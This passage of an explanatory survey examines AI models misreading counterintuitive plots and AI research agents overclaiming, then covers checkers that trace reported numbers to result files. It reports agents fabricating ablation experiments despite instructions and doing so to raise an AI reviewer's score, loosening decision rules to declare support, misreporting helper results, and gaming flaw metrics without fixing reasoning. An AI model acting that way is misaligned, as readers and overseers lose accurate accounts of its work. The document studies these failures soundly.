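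High scores can also depend on the particular data in a chart. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt charts from three existing benchmarks as code, then changed the data while keeping the question and design the same. On the benchmark with the most varied designs, GPT-5.4 answered 70.4% of questions correctly for the original charts and 71.8% for faithful reconstructions, but only 55.4% when the data changed. On a benchmark of conventional charts, its accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 91.6%. One explanation is that models partly rely on familiar charts and likely answers. But changing the data can also make a question harder, and Jiang and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the new chart required different visual reasoning.

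### When the plot contradicts expectations

A language model can predict a result before it sees any data. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) prompts a model to predict the correlation coefficient between two columns from their names and descriptions. If the same model later writes a caption for a plot, it can describe the pattern it predicted instead of the one shown.

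Simon Couch and Sara Altman designed a test of this called bluffbench. They work at Posit, a company that sells data-analysis tools and develops AI assistants that make and interpret plots. The first version, described in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025), used 11 well-known datasets that they had secretly altered. One was `mtcars`, a small table of car models that comes with the R programming language and appears in many tutorials. In the real data, fuel economy falls as horsepower rises. They subtracted each car's horsepower from the highest horsepower in the table, which exactly reversed the pattern. They then asked a model to plot the two columns and describe what it saw.

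Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all produced a plot with a clear upward trend but described the trend as downward. Claude called it a "strong negative correlation". Each model attempted every altered dataset three times and gave a correct description in only about one attempt in ten.

A second set of 13 tests, closer to ordinary work, used invented data with suggestive names. In one, exam scores had almost no relationship with weekly study time, except that students who studied for 20 to 25 hours scored far higher than everyone else. In the answers Couch and Altman quote, all three models mentioned that cluster, but Claude added that more study was associated with slightly better scores on average. The three models were about 50% to 65% accurate on this set.

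These errors could have come from poor vision or from expectation. To separate the two, Altman and Couch (2026), in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*, tested plots with neutral names such as `x` and `y`. They compared models that wrote the plotting code with models that received only the finished image:

| Model | Wrote the code and saw the plot | Saw only the image |
|---|---|---|
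| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 87% |

The models could therefore identify a trend when nothing in the names suggested a different one. But the image-only scores appear to come from the neutral plots, so they don't show that hiding the code would have corrected the descriptions of the altered plots.

A failed attempt to fix the problem gives better evidence. Altman and Couch passed each altered plot to a second copy of the model, which had no access to the conversation and was told to ignore the axis labels. This copy described the plots fairly accurately, but the main model, given these descriptions, usually doubted or ignored them. When the data had been altered so that larger diamonds were cheaper, the second copy correctly reported a negative relationship, but the main model still told the user that price rose with size.

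Other fixes helped with the invented datasets, but none of the fixes improved Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the altered well-known ones. Asking the model to write a private memo about the visual pattern before interpreting it raised its accuracy on the invented datasets to 92%. When Altman and Couch inserted the correct description at the start of the model's answer, the model often then contradicted it.

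An agent system could instead compare the second copy's description with the main model's caption and flag any disagreement. It couldn't publish the second description as the caption, because a caption that ignores the axis labels can't mention horsepower or fuel economy. The main model also shouldn't discard what it knows about cars. If horsepower seems to improve fuel economy, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the data, and a good analyst would report the upward trend and then question the column.

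### Expectations in human readers

People's beliefs also affect how they read scatterplots. Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, ran three experiments with 748 adults. In two of them, participants estimated the correlation in four scatterplots with axes labeled only X and Y. They then saw the same plots with real variable names, such as gun ownership and violent crime, or annual rainfall and the number of lawyers. They also rated how strongly they believed the two variables rose together.

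The true correlations were 0.4 and 0.6, and people estimated them quite accurately when the labels were neutral. With real variable names, people overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 if they believed in a relationship and underestimated it by about 0.1 if they thought the variables were unrelated. For one plot with a correlation of 0.4, the average estimate fell from 0.40 with neutral labels to 0.29 with real ones. The third experiment, in which participants saw neutral letters both times, ruled out the delay between viewings as the explanation.

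If the same shift applied to the exercise plot, someone who believed that exercise improves sleep would judge the correlation of 0.20 to be about 0.30. Exercise would then seem to explain 9% of the variance instead of 4%.

The models made much larger mistakes with `mtcars`, where they reversed the direction of a strong relationship. But the two studies can't be compared directly. All of Xiong and colleagues' plots showed positive correlations, and participants answered on a scale from 0 to 1, so they couldn't have reported a negative correlation. Couch and Altman think almost any human data scientist would notice the reversed trends, which seems likely, but they don't report a human score.

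### Scores rise on the original test

By June 2026, newer models had become much better at describing the altered datasets. Couch and Altman (2026), in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots*, list each model that set a new record:

| Model | Released | Correct on altered well-known datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
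| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The best recent models also scored uniformly high on the invented and neutral datasets. Couch and Altman describe the test as near saturation, though the best model, at 73%, still misdescribed about one plot in four. Most of Claude Fable 5's failures occurred when a safety filter misclassified the task as sensitive biology and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

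The test is small, so narrow gaps between models mean little. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 33, which is what 11 datasets with three attempts each would give. If the scores are out of 33, Claude Fable 5 beat Gemini 3.5 Flash by 24 correct answers to 22. The rise from 3 or 4 correct answers to 24 is much too large to dismiss because of the test's small size.

Most of this improvement came from newer models rather than better prompts. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) found the same for an earlier generation of models. But the rise on bluffbench might be partly because Posit had published the test, which may have been in the newer models' training data.

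The original test was also unusually simple. Each model received one plotting tool and a short, clear request, then interpreted its plot immediately. A working agent might make a plot after hundreds of messages, with long instructions and automatic reminders in its context. Couch and Altman report that several models scored higher on the invented datasets with Posit's own assistant than in the minimal setup. That result deserves more caution than the others because it promotes a Posit product and the company hasn't released the code that assembles the assistant's prompts.

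### Subtle problems in longer sessions

To make the test harder, Posit first hid the same kind of unexpected pattern in longer, more realistic sessions. To the researchers' surprise, this mostly failed to fool the newer models. They also asked a model to transform the data, then secretly restored the original pattern before the model saw the plot. The models reliably noticed that the transformation seemed to have had no effect.

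In July 2026, Posit released bluffbench2, which tests whether models notice small signs of faulty data. An agent first makes a few unrelated tables and plots in R, while routine reminders clutter the conversation. It then plots data with a realistic problem, such as a stuck sensor, swapped columns or measurements in different units. In one scatterplot of patient data, the cholesterol values from one study site lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing measurements with estimates.

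The agent earns a full point for mentioning the problem without a hint, or half a point if it does so only after the user asks what it sees in the plot. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 16%. Even if they earned only half points, they would have mentioned the problem in only 32% of cases.

A caption can overstate its evidence if its writer misses this kind of problem. Suppose 40 of the 200 adults in the exercise example came from a clinic that lost its sleep scores, and someone filled them in with values from the line fitted to the other 160. If the correlation among those 160 people was 0.20, its p-value would be about 0.011. Adding the 40 filled-in points would raise the correlation to about 0.22 and lower the p-value to about 0.0015. The caption might report both new numbers exactly as the code printed them, even though a fifth of the sleep scores were calculated from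 the fitted line rather than measured.

Posit attributes the low scores mainly to vision. When the researchers made the problems slightly more obvious, models usually reported them, which suggests they hadn't been noticing problems and keeping quiet. An earlier version of one plot had a denser cluster of suspicious points, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently reported it. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't rule out a failure of attention. A model might overlook 15 points on a line when summarising a whole plot and still find them if someone asks whether any points line up exactly. The follow-up question in bluffbench2 is too general to test this.

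Agents sometimes made the problems harder to notice by adding an unrequested fitted line and confidence band, and they detected far fewer problems in those plots. The agents chose when to add the line, so those plots may also have been harder in other ways, but the result is a good reason to draw the raw points first.

People also miss oddities in plots, especially when they are looking for something else. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post that tried a similar test on language models, describes an experiment by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher in which a dataset's points formed a picture of a gorilla. Students who had a specific hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice it than students who explored the data freely. Posit believes models lag behind human data scientists on bluffbench2 but reports no human score, so the size of any gap is unknown.

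The best models now seldom report an expected trend when the plot clearly shows a different one, even in long sessions. Some users may not benefit from this improvement, because Couch and Altman consider Claude Fable 5 too expensive for most of their users' data analysis. Even the strongest models they tested still miss small irregularities, and there is too little evidence to tell how much models have improved at judging the strength of a correlation or reading an error bar.

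## How the written conclusion outruns the result

Suppose the exercise agent avoids every mistake described so far. It plans one analysis, looks at the finished plot and writes an accurate caption: "Fairly clear evidence of a weak positive relationship (r = 0.20, n = 200)." The paper's conclusion can still read "Exercise improves sleep, and doctors should recommend it to patients who sleep badly." Although every number in the paper would still match the agent's files, that conclusion drops "weak" and adds a causal claim, medical advice and a group of people the agent never sampled.

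### The same estimates, a different verdict

The immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues isolates this step better than any other experiment. Claude Code and Codex tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same data as the 73 human teams. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, chose and ran its own statistical models, and wrote a conclusion, without human help or memory of other runs.

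The researchers ran each agent 20 times under each of three prompts. The first was neutral. The second told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who wanted tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Number of runs out of 20 | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
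|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code declared support | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex declared support | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Code's plan had a decision rule | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Codex's plan had a decision rule | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Under the neutral prompt, the agents declared support about as rarely as people did (8 of 72 human teams). The stated belief had little effect. Each agent's average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, and Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5, which could easily be chance. However, with only 20 runs per prompt, the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 38 percentage points. Beliefs had a much larger effect in the persona experiment described earlier, where each agent had to search many specifications and pick one.

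The third prompt produced the jump in Claude Code's verdicts mentioned earlier, although the share of significantly negative estimates in an average run rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. One rule Claude Code wrote under the neutral prompt required at least four of six coefficients to be negative with p < 0.05. If only a quarter of the estimates are significantly negative, the hypothesis will usually fail a rule like that.

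Claude Code mostly avoided this by not writing a criterion for a verdict. Twelve of its 20 plans under the third prompt had none, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared support. In three other runs, it loosened the criterion. One counted 16 of 18 effects pointing in the expected direction as support, and another relied on an estimate with a p-value of 0.10.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing rules, but their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When the prompt asked for support, they count 18 runs that declared it and 12 that had no rule, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also declared support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did (another passage in the paper gives the number of neutral plans with a rule as 12). A written rule gave little protection once the prompt asked for support, perhaps because the agent wrote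 the rule under the same instruction.

Claude Code was following the prompt's instruction, so the 90% figure measures how often it complied, not how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. Codex mostly did not follow the instruction, so the result may not apply to other agents either.

### Conclusions without a biased prompt

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) audited papers written by a system they had built. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code, changes the method until it scores better than the original, and writes a paper about the improvement. The researchers generated six papers from each of three published ones. For each original, an author who knew it well picked the best of the six, and the team compared the three chosen papers with the code and results behind them.

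The three chosen papers reported findings that were not evident in their figures, and the researchers give examples from two of them. They also give examples from two papers of auxiliary experiments that the system never ran, even though the writing agent's instructions explicitly prohibited such fabrication. The invented experiments tended to be in the ablations (tests that remove or alter part of a method to see how much it matters) and other secondary analyses, which reviewers check less closely than the main results.

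During development, Miyai and colleagues also saw the agent write plausible but unsupported explanations of why the new method did better in a table. When the agent described a figure, they saw it exaggerate the method's effectiveness beyond what the plot showed. The unsupported explanations are harder to catch, because a table showing that one method scored 91% and another 90% contains no information about the reason for the difference.

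The audit doesn't give the share of sentences that were wrong. It also covers the best three of 18 papers, so the average paper may have been worse. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

Kosmos is an AI system that alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes a report. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists judge 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists found 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, 82.1% of those about the literature, and only 57.9% of those that interpreted or combined results.

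These percentages match counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 interpretive statements, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02). Part of the gap may come from how the statements were judged, since a scientist can rerun an analysis but has to use judgement to assess an interpretation. An inaccurate interpretation may also be wrong for some reason other than overstatement.

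### Evidence that doesn't change the answer

An agent can also find evidence against its conclusion and keep the conclusion anyway. Suppose the exercise agent adjusts for age, and the correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.05, with a p-value of about 0.48. If the agent cites only the 0.20 correlation in its conclusion, it misstates what it knows.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the logs of research agents. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mainly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, running flame tests and observing colour changes. For a sample of logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps where the agent stated a hypothesis, tested it, gathered evidence, made a judgement, updated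 a belief or committed to an answer. It then marked which steps depended on which.

| Pattern | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis but designed no test of it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because a result refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

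The 68% is the share of logs with at least one unused result, so a long log counts even if the agent used all its other results. The rate was highest (82%) in tasks that mostly require following a known procedure, where agents performed best and an unused result may do no harm. The 60% rate in tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses is more worrying, because an ignored result there could rule out the agent's answer.

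The study did not compare the models with working scientists, who also ignore results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the logs and was also one of the three models tested, although its labels matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 logs. The other two, GPT-4o and the open model gpt-oss-120b, are now old.

The labels also depend on what an agent writes down. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its work and moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never stated a belief and updated it. When the researchers imposed a protocol that ties each change of belief to a specific piece of evidence, the agent went through the whole cycle. An agent may therefore have made some of the updates missing from the chemistry logs without writing them down.

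Researchers can avoid that problem by changing the data and checking whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports such an experiment on biological data. When the researchers shuffled the cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which leaves the evidence intact, agents gave the same answer 98% of the time. They were equally consistent when rerun on the original data. The researchers then removed the evidence for the official answer. Agents based on Claude models noticed the loss but still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Even when the researchers reversed the evidence, agents often kept their answer, usually without mentioning a conflict.

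A biologist might reasonably trust established knowledge over one strange dataset, but readers would expect the biologist to say so. If a model writes the paper and leaves this out, the paper presents a prior assumption as a finding from the data. Models made a similar error when they described the reversed `mtcars` plot as showing the usual trend.

An agent could catch some of these errors by checking its own paper, and *Into the Unknown* gave agents the chance to do so. The task description stated every condition the judge would later apply, including that each number trace back to a log. Agents had no time limit, and when one stopped, the researchers relaunched it to assess its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the submission complete. Most of the papers still failed the integrity check, and the researchers list lenient self-verification among the recurring weaknesses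 they saw in the logs.

### Agents that drop their claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents behaved more cautiously. For each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days and $3,000 of model use. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version. Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, for partly opposite reasons.

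In one case, the agent looked for a way to detect that a new table of data differs from the data a model was built for. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no signal of this kind was useful. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". It is an overclaim in favour of a null result, like concluding from a p-value of 0.051 that exercise and sleep are unrelated.

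The other question was about the personas that language models can adopt. Its reviewer, David Africa, found the paper "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of hiding what the agent had done. Caveats therefore don't guarantee an accurate impression, because a reader who can't find the main result among them can't tell how strong it is.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the code or logs that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusion more compelling. Both agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up as results came in. In the persona project, the agent compared its approach with a rival method that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. When the researchers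 repeated the first project with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative finding.

Every paper that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for *Into the Unknown* failed the integrity check, but this is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found. A single mismatch between a paper's text and its files was enough to fail that check, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a result more attractive. The instruction to double-check may also have helped, but two projects are too few to tell. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

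### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed at least four causes of overclaiming. They have directly measured one, the loss of caveats in summaries, but not in research agents. The evidence for the other three is indirect or observational.

Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so a model trained on published papers may learn that papers end in success. This would explain why Jr. AI Scientist gave groundless reasons for its improvements. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that poor reasoning comes from the underlying model rather than the software around it. In their analysis of what predicts success on a task, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the choice of software for 1.5%. But they compared only two fairly similar kinds of software, and they measured task success, not overclaiming. Even if the model is the source,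 the analysis can't separate the effect of published papers from that of later training.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Under the neutral prompt, the agents in the immigration study rarely declared support, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested settled on negative results. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would involve training otherwise identical models on literatures with different shares of null results.

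**Training that rewards pleasing answers.** Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people may give higher ratings to answers they agree with. Alizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models changed factual claims to avoid disagreeing with a user. In their own experiment, any effect of a user's stated belief on the verdicts was too small to detect, which is some evidence against eagerness to please as the main cause. An explicit instruction had a large effect on one agent, but following an instruction is different from flattering someone. Alizadeh and colleagues also suggest that the agent may have been trying to tell a coherent story or struggling with ambiguous evidence. None of these studies varied the training.

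Many systems send a draft to an AI reviewer, then have the agent revise it. In Jr. AI Scientist, the reviewer sometimes flagged a paper for having too few ablation studies. The writing agent often responded by inventing one, and the review score went up. The reviewer had access only to the paper, so it couldn't distinguish a real ablation from an invented one.

Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the agent not to invent data when a reviewer asked for an experiment it couldn't perform, and they gave it well-organised summaries of the real experiments. The summaries mattered more, because without enough real information the agent tended to invent results despite the instruction. Even with both remedies, invented experiments remained in the final papers. The researchers don't report how often the agent invented results with and without each remedy, so their account is an informed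 observation by the system's developers rather than a controlled test.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also went through many rounds of criticism, but they didn't invent results. After a first review of 3 out of 10, the agent on the persona project ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. In later rounds, both agents mainly narrowed their claims and added caveats. One difference is that these agents could still run experiments, while Jr. AI Scientist revises its paper after its experiments have finished. A demand for more evidence may be most dangerous when the agent can't get any. But criticism didn't remove the "huge leap". The agent's own reviewer pointed out that failure with six statistics doesn't show that no statistic would work, yet the claim was still in the paper that Nguyen rejected.

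Choosing papers by their review scores could mean keeping less accurate ones. Jr. AI Scientist wrote six papers from one of the originals, and the one the author chose scored 6 out of 10. Others scored 6.25 and 6.50, but Miyai and colleagues found more invented numbers and claims when they read them.

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured six flaws in AI-written papers, such as key claims that appear with nothing leading up to them, and found that ordinary revision left many of these flaws in place. When told which flaws were being measured, the model improved its scores without repairing the reasoning. None of the six measures covers claims that are too strong for their evidence, but a model told to avoid overclaiming might respond similarly, by adding "may" and "suggests" to sentences that remain unsupported.

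**Loss of caveats in summaries.** An agent usually writes its conclusion from a summary of its results, and its abstract from a summary of the paper. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compares 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to test how summarizing affects the scope of claims. A typical change is from "the treatment improved sleep in this trial" to "the treatment improves sleep", which presents a result about some patients as a general fact.

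DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B made broader claims than the original text in 26% to 73% of their summaries. Across the models, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times those for summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse, much as advice on p-values did for several models in the dichotomania study.

These summaries covered published research, so the rates may not apply to an agent's notes on its own experiments. But an agent can lose a caveat each time it rewrites a result. If the exercise agent had a 30% chance of dropping "weak" at each rewrite, first for the discussion, then for the conclusion and then for the abstract, the word would reach the abstract only about a third of the time. A model that writes the abstract from the conclusion alone can't recover a word that the conclusion left out.

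## Checking that a number comes from the experiment it describes

A checker can check against the records whether a correlation of 0.20 came from the right analysis, although whether that correlation is "strong" is partly a matter of judgement. With only the paper, the checker can test whether its numbers are consistent with each other. With the agent's files as well, it can look for the result behind each number. The agent can also record the source of each number as it writes, which leaves less to check afterwards.

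### Comparing the paper with itself

The program statcheck recomputes p-values from the other numbers printed beside them. Psychologists report tests in a format set by the American Psychological Association, such as "r(198) = .20, p = .005", where 198 is the degrees of freedom (for a correlation, the number of people minus two). *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* explains how the program converts an article to plain text, finds results in this format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

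Statcheck also allows for rounding. A correlation printed as .20 could be anything from .195 to .205, so its p-value could be from about .004 to .006. If the exercise agent had printed p = .02, statcheck would have flagged an inconsistency. If it had printed p = .07, statcheck would have flagged a "gross error", because the printed and recomputed values fall on opposite sides of .05.

Human authors often make these mistakes. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross error. The rates per p-value are lower, at 9.7% and 1.4% according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*.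 Some flags are false alarms, because a correct p-value can look wrong if the author used a one-tailed test or corrected for multiple tests (*Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*). The program also skips any result that isn't in APA format, and it has nothing to recompute in a paper that reports only an accuracy of 91%.

The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers published in 2017, checks averages instead. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports an average of 3.48. The 20 answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers can average 3.48. Possible averages are 0.05 apart, so about four in five wrong averages with two decimals would be impossible. With 100 people or more, every average with two decimals is possible, so GRIM could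 not detect a wrong one for the 200 adults in the exercise example.

Both tests are good at finding typing errors and can expose some invented numbers, but they usually miss a real number in the wrong place. Suppose the caption for all 200 adults mistakenly gave the result for the 100 women, "r(98) = .27, p = .007". Statcheck would pass it, because a correlation of .27 with 98 degrees of freedom does have a p-value of .007. A careful reader might notice that 98 degrees of freedom can't be right for 200 people. If the caption gave only "r = 0.27", nothing in the paper would contradict it. This gap is serious for papers written by agents, where misattribution seems to be more common than fabrication.

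### Comparing the paper with the agent's files

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a simple check that searches an agent's files for each number in the paper. On numbers they had labelled by hand, the check accepted 87% of the unsupported ones in one sample and 95% in the other. It accepted them because a misattributed number is in the files by definition, and an invented one often matches an entry by chance.

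They therefore built a checker that also tests whether a matching value has the right label. It uses no language model, so it gives the same answer every time.

The checker first makes two lists. One contains each number in the paper with the words around it or, for a number in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. The other contains each number in the result files that the agent's code wrote, with its label, such as a column heading or the rest of a log line. The checker leaves the agent's notes, code and any copies of the paper out of the second list, because a number in the agent's own prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

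It then searches the files for entries that match the paper's number when rounded to the same precision. One paper in the sample reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, which matched two entries. Another reported the result of 0.1000 mentioned earlier, which matched 24.

The third step scores how well the label of each matching entry fits the words in the paper:

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

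Here $C$ is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and $|C\cup E|$ counts the words that occur in either. An entry needs a score of at least 0.12. With ten words around the number and five in the label, one shared word gives a score of 0.08 and two give 0.18, so the entry needs two shared words.

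For 0.8749, the best entry was 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, which scored 0.38. For 0.1000, the best entry was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11. The checker correctly but narrowly rejected that setting.

A high score could still be a coincidence if a file contains many similar numbers with similar labels. In the last step, the checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, nearby values that the paper did not report. For 0.8749, these run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749. The checker certifies a number only if its score is above the threshold and higher than every decoy's. No decoy scored as high as 0.8749, so the checker certified it.

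Alfaqeeh and colleagues set both rules before anyone labelled a number, so they could not tune the rules to the labels. Human annotators had judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified came from the right source (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers that the researchers set aside for a final test, 27 of the 29 certified numbers came from the right source by the same measure.

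The label score alone raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys left that share unchanged and made the checker miss more good numbers. But when the researchers gave the checker deliberately wrong values, the decoys reduced the share it certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The label score is therefore the main protection against misattribution, while the decoys matter most if an agent invents a number.

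Neither rule catches every misattribution. Suppose the exercise agent's log contains the entry "women: exercise sleep correlation 0.27", and the paper gives 0.27 as the correlation for all adults. If ten meaningful words surround the number in the paper and three of them are "exercise", "sleep" and "correlation", the entry scores about 0.29. The decoys run from 0.17 to 0.37 in steps of 0.02, so they don't match the entries for everyone (0.20) or for men (0.13). If no other log entry matches them, the checker will certify the wrong number, because the formula has no special penalty for the word "women".

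### Why an uncertified number is not false

The checker finds only about a third of the traceable numbers in a paper. The researchers estimate that it certifies 23% of all reported results, so the rest still need checking.

In the hand-labelled samples, 80 of the 126 numbers that the checker did not certify came from the right source. A reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would therefore reject those 80 numbers along with the 46 unsupported ones.

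Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 correct numbers that the checker had missed to find out why. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but scored it just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and most of its words were about the others. In 18 cases, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a vague label. In the other 6, the decoys scored as well as the real value, as happens in a dense grid of similar results. All of these misses result from how the agent wrote its sentences or labelled its files, so they are not evidence that a number is wrong.

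This makes it hard to compare agents by the share of their numbers that the checker certifies. Across the 99 papers from *Into the Unknown* that the checker could process, it certified 76% of the numbers reported by GPT-6 Astra, 63% of those reported by GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because in their labelled samples, when a number was traceable, the checker found it about equally often for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents combined.

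That can't be the whole explanation. If the checker found only a third of the traceable numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, it could certify at most a third of all their numbers, but it certified 76%. It must therefore work much better on these papers than on most others, perhaps because their result files have clearer labels. The 76% also comes from only four papers, with 113 numbers in total.

The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret. The benchmark's LLM judge gave its papers almost the same average integrity score as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applies only two or three criteria about the source of numbers to each paper, so it mostly checks headline results. Claude Opus 5.5 may report those correctly and be less careful with the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, since they read only 14 of the uncertified numbers,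 too few to settle it. Some of the 14 were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and the agent had worked out others while writing and never saved them.

### Language models as verifiers

A language model can identify `rel_l2_std` as a standard deviation even if the sentence never uses those words. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same material that the human annotators saw first: the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files. They asked it to classify each number as traceable, from the wrong source, without a source or not a result.

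The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. The 19 that the model accepted were all real numbers from the wrong source.

The researchers compared the methods on 129 numbers that they had not used to tune any of them. Of these, 94 were traceable and 35 were not:

| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable | Unsupported |
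|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere in the files | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 | 1 |

When either method accepted a number, it was right 89% of the time. That figure depends on the share of numbers that are unsupported. If half the numbers in a paper were unsupported and the model made errors at the same rates as on the full sample, only about 73% of the numbers it accepted would be supported.

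The combination works well because the two methods make different mistakes. The model wrongly accepted 11 numbers and the checker wrongly accepted 6, but only one number was in both groups. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. When the model accepted a number that the checker had not certified, it was right 80% of the time. The researchers suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. The two methods are not fully independent, though, because the model is given only the three entries that the checker's search finds. If the true source isn't among them, the model can't identify it.

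Language models that grade whole papers may also disagree with each other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers from *Into the Unknown* with the same instructions and criteria. GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had passed 6 of them. Claude passed 12, including 7 that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

The two judges agreed 81% of the time on the integrity criteria. Random variation between gradings doesn't explain their disagreement, because each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of the criteria when it graded a paper more than once.

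The pass rate is so sensitive because a paper must meet all of its roughly 18 integrity criteria. The second judge marked 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria as failed, or about one per paper, which was enough to double the number of passes.

The headline figure of 114 failures in 135 papers therefore depends partly on which judge was used. If the second judge passed the same share of rejected papers across the whole benchmark as it did among the 24 in the sample, about 84 papers would fail. Because the sample is so small, a reasonable range is about 60 to 100, and the sample wasn't a simple random one. No human expert settled the disagreements, so it's unclear which judge is more accurate. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which could explain some of the gap.

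Comparisons between agents depended less on the judge. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by open-weight models. The second judge, itself an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. It failed 8.6 percentage points fewer of their criteria than the first judge did, compared with 2.2 points fewer for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open-weight models. This might be favouritism, but the differences in leniency between groups were not statistically significant.

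### Recording the source while writing

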